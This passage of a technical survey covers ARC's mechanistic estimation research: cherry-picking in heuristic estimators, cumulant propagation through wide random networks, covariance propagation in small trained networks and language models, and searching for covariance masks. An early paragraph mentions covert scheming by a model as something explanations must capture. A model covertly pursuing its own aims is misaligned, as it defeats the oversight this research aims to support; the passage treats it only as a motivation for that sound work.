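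*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* raises cherry-picking as a separate unsolved problem. If an argument computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones, the estimator might return their total, and then we need a measure of quality that marks the argument as poor. Or the estimator might be responsible for detecting the selection. Christiano and his co-authors suggest surprise accounting as a possible measure, since it adds a penalty for every computation. They expect it to help in searching for good arguments but not to stop bad ones from misleading the estimator. The table for six variables shows a limit of this approach, because a penalty for length is the same on average for the random half and the positive half.

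Those two halves differ in the rule that produced them, so it is safer to compare rules for choosing correlations than individual lists. A rule such as "track every covariance" prevents us from picking entries by their sign, and we can measure its average error over many circuits. That average again depends on a distribution, but when we want to compare methods on a stated class of networks, the distribution is part of the question.

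Information gain, from the previous section, can score a list by how well it describes all the variables together, instead of by its estimate of one number. If the estimator uses the maximum entropy distribution for whatever π leaves out, adding a correct covariance never makes this score worse. In the first example, each pair saves about 0.21 bits per run and the two together save 0.42, so the full list scores better than the empty one even though their estimates agree.

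However, this score rewards every correlation, including those with no effect on the output, and a large network has far too many to track. Yet a list scored only by how well it explains performance could leave out what ARC most wants to find. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* called this a problem of capacity allocation. An explanation would have to cover any scheming by the model (covertly pursuing its own aims), even if the scheming had no effect on performance, without also covering everything else that had no effect. The commenter did not see how any method of choosing explanations could do this.

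## Wide random networks: tracking every cumulant up to a chosen order

When a network's weights are random, a simple rule can determine the tracked set before anyone looks at the weights. Wu and colleagues use such a rule for wide networks instead of searching for an argument π. Their π contains every cumulant up to some order K among the neurons of each layer, where K depends only on the network's width and the required accuracy. They compare the rule's average error over random weights with the error of sampling that uses the same amount of compute.

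### The estimation problem

The networks are multilayer perceptrons, which alternately multiply a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and apply a fixed function φ to each number in the result. They do not apply φ after the last matrix. The input, the output and each of the L hidden layers consist of n numbers, where n is the width. Zᵢ is the number that enters φ at neuron i, and Aᵢ = φ(Zᵢ) is the neuron's output. By default φ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

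Every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. ReLU roughly halves the mean square of the numbers that enter it, and the next matrix doubles it, so the numbers stay about the same size from layer to layer.

The inputs are independent standard normals, and the task is to estimate the mean of each output over these inputs for one particular set of weights. Much of the theory of random networks averages instead over the weights for a fixed input. That average doesn't help here because it is 0 for every output, since negating the last matrix negates the output. For a particular wide network with one hidden layer, the mean outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.8, and only the weights determine their signs.

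The baseline is Monte Carlo sampling. The average of N runs has a mean squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output in a single run. Wu and colleagues divide every mean squared error by V, so an estimate with an error of 1/10,000 is as accurate as the average of 10,000 runs. Each run takes about n² operations per layer. With depth held constant, sampling therefore needs about n²/ε² operations to reach a squared error of ε².

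### Through the matrix

The algorithm begins with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has variance 1, and every other cumulant is 0. The algorithm then updates the cumulants twice per layer, once for the matrix and once for φ, and never runs the network on an input.

The matrix step is exact, because cumulants are linear in each of their entries. For two neurons in the next layer,

κ(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) = Σ Wᵢₐ Wⱼᵦ κ(Aₐ, Aᵦ),

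where the sum runs over all pairs of neurons a and b in the layer before. A cumulant of order r needs r weights in each term instead of two. There are n^r such cumulants, and if the algorithm applies the matrix to one index at a time, updating them all takes about n^(r+1) operations. Most of the cost therefore comes from the highest order, K.

### Through the activation function

In an arithmetic circuit, the only nonlinear steps are products, and there is an exact rule for the cumulants of a product. ReLU has no such rule, so Wu and colleagues write it as a series of Hermite polynomials. The first few are

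He₀(z) = 1, He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z.

If Y is a standard normal, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials of Y has mean 0. This makes it easy to find the coefficients of the series:

φ(z) = h₀ + h₁He₁(z) + (h₂/2!)He₂(z) + (h₃/3!)He₃(z) + …, where hₖ = E[φ(Y)Heₖ(Y)].

For ReLU, h₀ and h₂ are both 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, h₁ is 1/2, h₃ is 0 and h₄ is about −0.399. Cutting the series off at any degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error under Y.

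Neurons differ in their means and variances, so the algorithm expands φ separately for each neuron, around a normal distribution with that neuron's estimated mean and variance. The coefficients h₀ and h₁ are then the mean output and average slope of φ under that distribution. For ReLU, the average slope is the probability that the input is positive.

A general formula in the paper expresses the cumulants of the outputs A in terms of these coefficients and the cumulants of Z. For the mean of a single neuron's output, it gives

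E[φ(Z)] = h₀ + (h₃/3!)κ(Z, Z, Z) + (h₄/4!)κ(Z, Z, Z, Z) + …

The first term is the answer for a Gaussian, and the others correct for how Z differs from one. For example, Z might follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a Gaussian. With mean 0 and variance 1, its fourth cumulant is 1.2. The Gaussian term gives a mean ReLU output of 0.399, and the fourth-order correction brings this down to 0.379. The true value is 0.382.

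The series is infinite, as are the corresponding series for covariances and higher cumulants, so the algorithm needs a rule that limits which cumulants it tracks and which terms it computes.

### Choosing by size

The rule comes from the typical size of each cumulant in a wide random network. Suppose for the moment that the outputs A of one layer are independent. A third-order cumulant of three different neurons in the next layer is then

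κ(Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zₖ) = Σ WᵢₐWⱼₐWₖₐ κ(Aₐ, Aₐ, Aₐ),

with one term for each neuron a. Each weight is about 1/√n in size, so the product of three is about n^(−3/2), with a random sign. The n terms mostly cancel, and their sum grows only like √n, so the cumulant has a size of about 1/n.

Each index in κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zⱼ) appears twice, so the weights enter as squares. The products WᵢₐWᵢₐWⱼₐWⱼₐ are all positive, so they do not cancel. Each is about 1/n², and n of them add up to about 1/n. This fourth-order cumulant is therefore as large as a third-order one, while other fourth-order cumulants are much smaller.

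Wu and colleagues prove that these sizes are upper limits even when the outputs are not independent, provided φ is a polynomial. Leaving out constant factors, they are:

| Cumulant of Z | Squared size | Size at n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances | 1 | 1 |
| Covariances of two different neurons | 1/n | 1/16 |
| Order three | 1/n² | 1/256 |
| Order four, every index an even number of times | 1/n² | 1/256 |
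| Order four, all others | 1/n³ | 1/4,096 |

To reach a squared error of about n^(−K), the algorithm can leave out any cumulant whose squared size is n^(−K) or less. When K is 2, it keeps means, variances and covariances. In general, π contains every cumulant up to order K, and for odd K it also needs some information about the cumulants of order K + 1. If the user asks for a squared error of ε², the algorithm takes the smallest K for which n^(−K) ≤ ε².

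The algorithm uses the same test to choose which terms to compute in the activation step. Each term is a product of cumulants, so its typical size is the product of their sizes, and the algorithm drops the term if the square of that size is n^(−K) or less. The third- and fourth-order corrections to a neuron's mean have a squared size of 1/n², so the algorithm drops them when K is 2 and keeps them when K is 3.

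π can be enormous under this rule. A layer of 256 neurons has about 183 million distinct cumulants of order four, while a whole network of this width with four hidden layers has only 327,680 weights.

### When the same neuron appears twice

The test by size works for different neurons but fails when a neuron is paired with itself. Take two jointly Gaussian inputs to ReLU, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be ρ. The covariance of the outputs is

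h₁²ρ + (h₂²/2!)ρ² + (h₃²/3!)ρ³ + … = ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

In the first layer of a network of width 256, the correlation between two different neurons is typically about 1/√256, or 1/16. A neuron's correlation with itself is 1, and in that case the series gives the variance of its output.

| ρ | First term | First two terms | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.015625 | 0.015936 | 0.015936 |
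| 1 | 0.25 | 0.330 | 0.341 |

For two different neurons, the first term leaves an error of about 2%, which shrinks as the network gets wider and ρ gets smaller. For a single neuron, the error is 27% at every width. Adding the second term reduces it to about 3%, and some error remains after any finite number of terms.

This error carries over to the next layer. A neuron's variance there is mostly a weighted sum of the output variances in the previous layer, so it would also be about 27% low. If the neuron has mean 0, its mean ReLU output is proportional to its standard deviation and would be about 14% low, however wide the network is.

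Wu and colleagues avoid the problem with power cumulants, which are cumulants of powers of different neurons' outputs, such as κ(Aᵢ², Aⱼ). The algorithm expands φ² in Hermite polynomials as well as φ, and φ³ and higher powers if K requires them. Ordinary cumulants with repeated entries then follow from identities:

κ(Aᵢ, Aᵢ) = E[Aᵢ²] − E[Aᵢ]²

κ(Aᵢ, Aᵢ, Aⱼ) = κ(Aᵢ², Aⱼ) − 2E[Aᵢ]κ(Aᵢ, Aⱼ)

In the ReLU example, E[A²] is 1/2 and E[A]² is 1/(2π), so the exact variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. The coefficient for φ² now includes all of the infinitely many terms that did not shrink with width.

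### The extra trace when K is odd

When K is 1, the algorithm tracks the means, but the variances are just as large and it cannot ignore them. When K is 3, the same is true of the fourth-order cumulants in which every index appears an even number of times. It would be possible to track each of these separately, but their total is enough. For K = 1 the total is the sum of all the variances in the layer, which is the trace of the covariance matrix. For K = 3 it is

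Σ κ(Aᵢ, Aᵢ, Aⱼ, Aⱼ),

summed over all i and j.

The layer's average variance is enough because the next weight matrix is random. The variance of neuron i in the next layer is roughly Σ Wᵢₐ²Var(Aₐ). The squared weights all have the same average and are unrelated to the variances, so replacing each variance with the layer's average changes the result only slightly. The squared change is of order 1/n, which is within the error allowed when K is 1.

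Here is the whole algorithm for K = 2, where no extra trace is necessary:

1. At each matrix W, multiply the list of means by W, and replace the covariance matrix Σ with WΣWᵀ.
2. At each activation, treat every neuron's input as normal, and calculate the exact mean and variance of its output.
3. For every pair of different neurons, multiply the covariance by h₁ for the first neuron and by h₁ for the second.
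4. After the last matrix, return the means.

With ReLU, the third step multiplies each covariance by the estimated probabilities that the two neurons are active. This product is only the first term of the series, but Wu and colleagues find that calculating each pair exactly would hardly improve the estimates in these networks.

For K = 1, the algorithm keeps a list of means and one average variance, and takes about as much computation as two runs of the network. Every version is exact for a network with one hidden layer, because the numbers entering φ are then weighted sums of normal inputs and so are also normal.

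### More terms, or cheaper storage

K can only be a whole number, and each increase multiplies the cost of the basic algorithm by about n. The augmented version offers something in between by tracking parts of the next order that are cheap to carry. For K = 3, the basic version keeps one number from order four. The augmented version keeps the n × n table of sums

Σ κ(Aᵢ, Aⱼ, Aₐ, Aₐ),

taken over a for each pair i and j. It leaves out only the part of the fourth-order cumulants that these sums do not determine. This reduces the error by a constant factor, and for K of 3 or more it does not change the largest term in the basic algorithm's operation count.

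The factorised version tracks the same cumulants as the basic one and returns the same estimate, but it stores the highest order differently. For K = 3, it writes the n³ third-order cumulants as a sum of products of three smaller arrays P, Q and R:

κ(Aᵢ, Aⱼ, Aₖ) = Σ PᵢₛQⱼₛRₖₛ, averaged over the orderings of i, j and k.

To apply a weight matrix W, the algorithm replaces P, Q and R with WP, WQ and WR without writing out the full table. The number of columns in each array is proportional to n, so this step takes about n³ operations instead of n⁴.

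The disadvantage of factorising is that the arrays grow with depth. For K = 3, each layer adds 6n columns, which all later layers have to carry. The number of operations therefore grows with the square of the depth, whereas in the basic version it is proportional to depth. The largest terms in the operation counts are 30n³L² for the factorised version and (7/3)n⁴L for the basic one. By this measure, the factorised version needs fewer operations when the width is more than about 13 times the number of hidden layers.

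### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about the squared error, averaged over random weights, as the width grows. Both theorems assume a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial activation functions. They also assume that the target ε is at most 1 and shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, which keeps K bounded.

- Theorem 5.1: the basic algorithm achieves a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²).
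- Theorem 5.2: if ε² is also O(1/n²), the factorised algorithm achieves the same error in time O(n/ε²).

The first theorem only matches sampling, and the second improves on it by a factor of n. The gap comes from rounding K up. If ε² is exactly n^(−K), the basic algorithm's n^(K+1) operations equal n/ε², which beats sampling. But if ε² is slightly below n^(−2), the algorithm has to use K = 3, and its n⁴ operations are about n²/ε². Factorising reduces n⁴ to n³, or about n/ε². This helps only when K is at least 3, so the second theorem needs the extra condition.

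The guarantee is an average over weights, so it does not rule out large errors on particular networks. The theorems also do not cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to most activation functions, but ReLU's Hermite coefficients become unbounded as a neuron's variance approaches zero. They also do not expect the full series to converge at any fixed width for non-polynomial functions. They expect only that a fixed number of terms becomes accurate as the width grows.

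### Experiments against sampling

The experiments therefore test the case the theorems leave out. Wu and colleagues ran all four versions (basic, augmented, factorised, and both changes together) on ReLU networks with widths up to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They varied K from 1 to 4 and used five random sets of weights for each configuration. They estimated the true means by averaging 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) runs.

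At width 256, the factorised versions compared with sampling as follows:

| Hidden layers | Result for the same number of operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

The error also depended on width as the theory predicts. With four hidden layers, it was close to proportional to n^(−K) in the wider networks. Results for the GELU and tanh activation functions were similar to those for ReLU.

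Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, but this did not close the gap.

The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not running time. It also leaves out repeated work that a better program could avoid, such as computing κ(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) and κ(Zⱼ, Zᵢ) separately. When running time is measured, the algorithms still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers. But according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, they often take longer than sampling to reach the same accuracy, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the code.

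The method also estimates the probabilities of rare events well. With K = 3 and about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, its relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

### Removing the special treatment of repeated neurons

To check that power cumulants and the extra trace were necessary, Wu and colleagues removed both. The ablated algorithm uses the same cut-off series to calculate every cumulant, including variances and others with repeated entries. When K is odd, it sets the extra trace to zero. For K = 1, it has no information about variances and uses a variance of 1 for every neuron's input.

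The error of this version levelled off as the networks got wider instead of shrinking like n^(−K), and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

For even K, the full and ablated algorithms track the same cumulants. With K = 4, both track every cumulant up to fourth order in each layer, and they differ only in how they calculate those with repeated indices, which the ablated algorithm calculates badly. These are a small minority, since a layer has n variances and about n²/2 covariances, but they are also the largest. A good choice of π is therefore not enough if the estimator calculates the most important cumulants badly.

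### Deep and narrow networks

Depth is the method's main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, and in their experiments it grew roughly like L^K in the deeper networks. The error from sampling does not grow with depth.

This explains why the advantage disappears between four and eight hidden layers. With K = 4, doubling the depth should multiply the squared error by about 16. The factorised algorithm also needs about 3.6 times as many operations, while a sampled run needs 1.8 times as many. Together, these make the algorithm about 30 times worse relative to sampling, enough to cancel most of its advantage at four layers. A wider network would restore the advantage, because the error falls as n grows.

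The rule also works poorly for narrow networks, because it assumes that each higher order is much smaller than the last, which isn't true with few neurons. In narrow networks with many layers, increasing K sometimes made the estimate worse, and some errors were more than ten times the error of a single sampled run. We also can't reduce the error as far as we like by increasing K at a fixed width, because the theorems apply only as n grows.

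No one yet knows whether any mechanistic estimator can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones at very high accuracy. Wu and colleagues believe that a method whose error does not increase with depth is possible. ARC has since launched a contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

### Training a network with the estimate

The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so in principle they can replace sampled losses in training. Wu and colleagues tested this by training a student network to imitate a random teacher. Both networks had four hidden layers, with width 16 in the teacher and 8 in the student. The loss was the mean squared difference between their outputs.

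To estimate this loss, they treated the two networks as one large network whose halves receive the same input but have no connections between them. Covariance propagation (K = 2) then gives the means, variances and covariances of the outputs. For a teacher output T and the matching student output S,

E[(T − S)²] = (E[T] − E[S])² + Var(T) + Var(S) − 2Cov(T, S).

They compared this with ordinary training on batches of 36 random inputs, which took a similar amount of computation per step. Both methods ran for 256 steps. Training on the estimate worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

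Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the student's weights stop being random as it learns, and the guarantees do not cover trained weights. ARC expects particular higher-order cumulants to become much more important for such weights. Second, the mechanistic estimate has no noise but can be wrong in the same direction at every step, whereas a sampled loss is noisy but correct on average, so its errors partly cancel over many steps.

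The ReLU example suggests how such an error could arise. As a student neuron learns to copy a teacher neuron, their correlation approaches 1, but the algorithm still uses only the first term of the series for their covariance because they are different neurons. For standard normal inputs, that term approaches 0.25, while the true covariance approaches 0.341. The estimate would understate how well the student matches the teacher, and the error would grow as the match improved.

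## Small trained networks: how far means and covariances go

The accuracy guarantees for wide random networks do not cover trained weights, so the evidence about trained networks comes from experiments. In most of the studies below, researchers choose in advance which statistics to track, usually all the means and covariances in each layer, then carry them through the network and compare the result with sampled runs.

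### Deduction and projection

Gabriel Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, his bachelor's thesis at Harvard, gives a general recipe for such estimates. The estimator keeps a simplified description of how the values in a layer are distributed, and updates it in two steps:

1. Deduction: work out exactly what the next layer does to the current distribution.
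2. Projection: replace the result with the closest member of a chosen family of simpler distributions.

Without the projections the calculation would be exact, but the distribution would soon be too complicated to handle.

Covariance propagation takes the family to be all multivariate Gaussians. Wu measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another, so the closest Gaussian is the one with the same means and covariances. The method therefore tracks every mean and covariance in the layer and sets all higher cumulants to zero. If the family contained only Gaussians with independent components, π would reduce to the means and variances.

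Wu suggests that either such a method has no argument π, because the argument's content is built into the estimator, or the choice of family is the argument. He doesn't think much depends on which view is right. The match between families and tracked cumulants also stops at order two, since he knows of no natural family that corresponds to tracking cumulants up to order three or more.

Projection can cause arbitrarily large errors even when a neuron's tracked mean and variance are correct. Let x be a standard normal, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−a). Since a is never negative, b is always 0. But a Gaussian with the same mean as a (0.399) and the same variance (0.341) is negative about 25% of the time, so the estimated mean of b is 0.086. If the weight between the two neurons were −100 instead of −1, the estimate would be 8.6 and the true mean would still be 0. With Gaussian inputs, such errors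 can start only at the second hidden layer.

### Language models

Wu and Jacob Hilton tried several families on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The models had one, two or four layers and took text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). Wu and Hilton estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction when the input tokens were drawn independently from a specified distribution, such as random hexadecimal strings or common English words. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these with 4.3 billion runs per distribution, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs.

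They first tried methods based on propagating covariances through the layers. These did not perform well, though Wu gives no figures. He attributes this to the activations being far from Gaussian, especially when the inputs could take only a few values.

The main comparison therefore used simpler families that describe only the end of the network:

- The Gaussian logit difference method tracks one gap, between the target token's score and the highest score. It fits a formula based on the Gaussian to the gap's mean and standard deviation.
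- Quadratic logit decomposition splits the final vector of 512 activations into its component along one chosen direction and everything else. It rescales the vector first so that the two parts are uncorrelated, and then treats them as independent. Every sampled value of one part can be combined with every sampled value of the other, so 65,000 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

In the second method, the presumption of independence replaces only the higher-order relations between the two parts, since their covariances are already zero.

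Importance sampling did better than both quadratic logit decomposition and the Gaussian logit difference. It draws inputs that are more likely to produce the target token, then corrects for the bias this introduces. Quadratic logit decomposition came second, and the Gaussian logit difference barely improved on giving every token the same estimate. Both of these methods take their statistics from sampled runs, so neither is fully mechanistic.

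### Networks trained on statistics alone

Another way to test a family of statistics is to see whether a network can learn a task from them. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) does this with methods from statistical physics.

They start from the loss. If a network should output t for every example in a class, and its outputs for that class have mean μ, then the average squared error is

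‖μ − t‖² + the sum of the output variances.

Higher cumulants of the output do not appear. In earlier layers, they matter only if a later activation function turns them into means or covariances. Fischer and colleagues argue that this effect is small inside a wide network because higher cumulants shrink as the width grows. They also derive conditions under which the Gaussian approximation still holds after training. The first layer is different because it sums over inputs instead of neurons, so the higher cumulants of the data can matter there if there are few inputs.

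Fischer and colleagues' "statistical model" has the same weights as an ordinary network, but it takes in the means and covariances of each class and returns those of the outputs. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss computed from the output statistics. They then put the trained weights back into the ordinary network and test it on real examples. In effect, π contains a separate list of means and covariances for each class.

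The simplest task shows how a network can use a covariance. Each of its two classes consists of two round clusters of points in the plane, each with variance 0.05 in every direction. Class A has clusters around (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and class B has clusters around (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Both classes have mean 0 and a variance of 0.3 in each coordinate, but the covariance between the coordinates is 0.25 in class A and −0.25 in class B.

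One example is a neuron that computes z = x₁ + x₂ and applies φ(z) = z + z²/2, one of the activation functions in the study. The variance of z is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1 in class A and 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1 in class B. Since z has mean 0, the mean of φ(z) is half its variance, which is 0.55 in class A and 0.05 in class B. The neuron therefore turns a difference in covariance into a difference in means, which the output layer can use.

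Fischer and colleagues also ran larger tests, all on fully connected networks with this activation function:

| Task | Accuracy when trained on examples | Accuracy when trained on means and covariances |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | About 94% or more | 3.3 points lower |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes) | 34.8% | 37.6% |
| Two classes with equal means and covariances | About 96% or more | 50%, the same as guessing |

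On MNIST, most of the loss in accuracy came from simplifying the data rather than the calculation inside the network. An ordinary network trained on artificial images, drawn from a Gaussian with each class's means and covariances, was 2.4 points less accurate than one trained on real images. Restricting the hidden layers to means and covariances as well lowered accuracy by another 0.9 points.

The statistical model may have done better on CIFAR-10 because its training was less noisy. It used averages over all 50,000 training images, while ordinary training used batches of 100. Both accuracies are far below what convolutional networks achieve, so this is evidence about weak classifiers.

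The last task was designed so that means and covariances would not be enough, because the classes first differ in their third-order cumulants. Adding the third-order cumulants of the input to the first layer nearly closed the gap with ordinary training. The later layers still needed only means and covariances.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each class has 307,720 variances and covariances, or about three million for the ten classes, while the smallest MNIST network in the study has about 80,000 weights and biases. Third-order cumulants would add 81 million numbers per class.

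### Exact covariance formulas

The difficult step in covariance propagation is finding the covariance of two neurons' outputs. For ReLU, Wu considers integrating numerically for each pair of neurons, or applying ReLU to one neuron at a time and projecting back to a Gaussian after each. He prefers the numerical method because every extra projection can add error.

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, give a formula for any activation function whose mean output is known. If Zᵢ and Zⱼ are jointly Gaussian with means μᵢ and μⱼ, standard deviations σᵢ and σⱼ, and correlation ρ, then

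Cov(φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)) = Σ (ρᵏ/k!) × σᵢᵏ(∂ᵏE[φ(Zᵢ)]/∂μᵢᵏ) × σⱼᵏ(∂ᵏE[φ(Zⱼ)]/∂μⱼᵏ),

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is the Hermite series from the previous section, with the coefficients written as derivatives.

Wright and colleagues checked the formula on two ReLU neurons whose inputs had variance 1 and correlation 0.5, for a range of means. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four. An approximation from 2019 was off by up to 0.116.

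The next test applied covariance propagation to a convolutional network trained on MNIST. Each of 200 trials took a test image, added Gaussian noise with a random covariance matrix, and compared the estimated means and variances of the ten output scores with those from 75,000 sampled runs. The average ratio of sampled to estimated mean was between 0.999 and 1.001 for every score, and the same ratio for variances was between 1.001 and 1.009. An older method, which approximates the network by a simpler piecewise linear one, gave variance ratios between 1.38 and 1.73.

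A variance sampled from 75,000 runs is uncertain by about 0.5%, so much of the scatter between trials could be sampling noise. But the average ratios are above 1 for all ten scores, which suggests that the method slightly underestimates the variance.

This is the best agreement that any of these studies reports for a trained network, but the problem was easier because the inputs are noisy versions of a single image rather than the whole data set. If the noise is small enough that few neurons switch on or off, the network is close to linear over those inputs, and covariance propagation is exact for a linear network.

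More accurate covariances made little difference in training. Wright and colleagues trained small Bayesian networks, whose weights are uncertain, on nine standard regression data sets. Their formula did better than the 2019 approximation on five, equally well on three and worse on one, but every difference was smaller than the variation between random splits of the data.

Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, derive exact formulas for several activation functions, including ReLU, GELU and sine. They also cover residual layers, which add their input back to their output. The variance of this sum depends on the covariance between the layer's input and the activation. For Gaussian inputs, that covariance equals the covariance between the layer's input and the activation function's input, multiplied by the function's average slope.

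On random networks with high-variance inputs, Kuang and Lin report median KL divergences tens to thousands of times smaller than those of common alternatives. On a Bayesian network, the KL divergence between their result and sampling was about a tenth of that for a leading deterministic method. Their formulas are exact for a single layer with Gaussian inputs, but they would not correct the estimate of 0.086 above, because that error comes from treating a as Gaussian.

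### Finding the second-largest number

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, small enough that one might hope to explain them completely. The group ARC has studied longest consists of recurrent networks, which read a list of numbers one at a time and update a set of hidden neurons after each. They then score every position in the list, and the position of the second-largest number should score highest. The inputs are independent standard normals, and the aim is to estimate the network's accuracy.

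The smallest of these networks that ARC describes takes two numbers as input and has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters. It is wrong on about one input in 13,000, and ARC estimates this rate without using covariances. In each of six regions of the plane, the difference between the two scores is a linear function of the inputs, a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with both coefficients positive. In four regions, the larger coefficient is the one that guarantees the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only in a thin wedge near the line x₀ = x₁. The wedge covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 part in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. ARC puts the total surprise at about 40 bits and considers this a full understanding.

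ARC also built a version by hand that is always right, and we can use it to see what covariance propagation would do. Its hidden neurons first hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), and then ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The first number's score is ReLU(x₁ − x₀) − ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and the second number's score is the negative of that. Suppose the estimator also tracks covariances with the inputs, and treats the score difference and x₀ − x₁ as jointly Gaussian when it calculates the accuracy.

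| What the estimator tracks | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Means and variances only | 50% |
| Covariances as well, using the first term of the series | 84% |
| Covariances as well, using the exact formula | 100% |

The middle row uses the shortcut that adds almost no error in wide random networks. It fails here because the two hidden neurons receive opposite inputs, with a correlation of −1. After the first number, the first term gives −0.25 for the covariance of their outputs, but the true value is −0.159.

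The case of three numbers is harder to handle with means and covariances. If all three numbers change sign, the second-largest stays in the same position. If the scores also stayed the same, their covariances with the inputs would all be zero, and a single Gaussian would not capture the relation between the scores and the inputs.

For networks that read four to eight numbers, Wu therefore used a mixture of up to 10,000 Gaussians. These networks had three to six hidden neurons and fewer than 100 parameters. The mixture starts with one Gaussian for each possible pair of positions of the largest and second-largest numbers. At each ReLU, the estimator splits every Gaussian into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, and keeps the 10,000 most probable cases. Within a case, the hidden neurons are linear functions of the inputs, so the estimator only has to track the case's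 probability and the means and covariances of the inputs.

A network that reads four numbers and has three hidden neurons has at most 49,152 cases. One that reads eight numbers and has six hidden neurons has up to about 16 quadrillion, so the estimator has to discard nearly all of them.

Wu reports that the method consistently underestimated accuracy by many percentage points. One possible reason is that the projections gradually lose information about conditions already applied. If we condition a standard normal on being positive and replace the result with a Gaussian, that Gaussian is positive only 91% of the time. Applying a condition that earlier ones already imply can therefore lower the estimated probability, which should stay the same.

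The estimate was still useful as a training target. Wu took networks he had already trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and adjusted their weights to raise the estimated accuracy. The true accuracy usually rose too, although training on a smoothed accuracy measured on samples usually worked better. Training uses the estimate only to find which changes to the weights would help, so it can still work when the estimate is too low by a roughly constant amount.

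ARC's results on larger networks also show how quickly the difficulty grows. For a network with three inputs, 32 parameters and 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions to check. Its estimates did about as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

ARC has no adequate estimate for a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It worked out what five of the network's 16 hidden neurons do. One, for example, holds approximately the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that ARC could not interpret. ARC says it would regard an estimate that matched sampling on a network of this size as a major research breakthrough. When ARC announced its contest for random networks, it said that good estimates for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models",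 and that it hopes to build up to them.

### When an estimate agrees with sampling

An estimate for one network can be right by chance, for instance because two errors cancel. To guard against this, ARC adds enough noise to a network's weights to change its accuracy noticeably, and averages the squared error of the estimate over many noisy copies. Averaging over networks trained from different random seeds is better but takes more compute.

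A method can pass this test without tracking the statistics that account for the network's performance. In the four-cluster task, Fischer and colleagues trained some networks on the covariances of the two classes and others on the separate means of the four clusters. Both kinds reached at least 91% accuracy but learned different solutions. When training switched from class covariances to cluster means, the weights changed almost as fast as at the start of training. The rate of change did not jump like this when training switched from cluster means to ordinary examples, which suggests that networks trained on examples rely on something close to the cluster means.

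A network with four hidden neurons and the activation function φ(z) = z + z²/2 can compute 4x₁x₂, which is positive when the two coordinates have the same sign. Using the class covariances of 0.25 and −0.25, an estimator would calculate mean outputs of 1 for class A and −1 for class B. Both values are exact. The method would also give the correct mean output after any change to the weights, because with this activation function the mean output depends on the inputs only through their means and covariances.

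The network classifies 97.5% of points correctly, but the class means and covariances do not explain this accuracy. If we keep the weights fixed and replace each class with a single Gaussian that has the same means and covariances, the accuracy falls to 81%, although the mean outputs are still 1 and −1. The accuracy depends on the points lying in separate clusters, which the means and covariances do not capture.

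## Searching for which covariances to track in a network

None of the studies in the previous section searched for the covariances that matter in a given network. The most explicit account of such a search is a forum post written soon after ARC's October 2024 overview. The post is a proposal without experiments. Its author calls it tentative and warns readers not to take it as ARC's view.

### Masks and their score

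The proposal builds on covariance propagation with Gaussians. An argument π specifies a mask for each layer, which is a table with one row and one column per neuron. The estimator keeps the covariances marked 1 and sets those marked 0 to zero. The diagonal entries are always 1, so it keeps every variance. At each layer, the estimator computes the means and covariances that follow from the previous layer's Gaussian, then applies the mask before moving to the next layer.

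A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs and therefore 2^130,816 possible masks. To choose among them, the author adapts surprise accounting. We run the network on N random inputs, record the outputs y₁, …, y_N, and look for the mask that minimises

−Σ log₂ P(yⱼ | π) + the price of π,

where P(y | π) is the density that the estimator's final Gaussian assigns to the output y. The sum is the surprise left in the output. For the price, the author considers the three measures from the section on the Boolean circuit: description length, information gain and computation.

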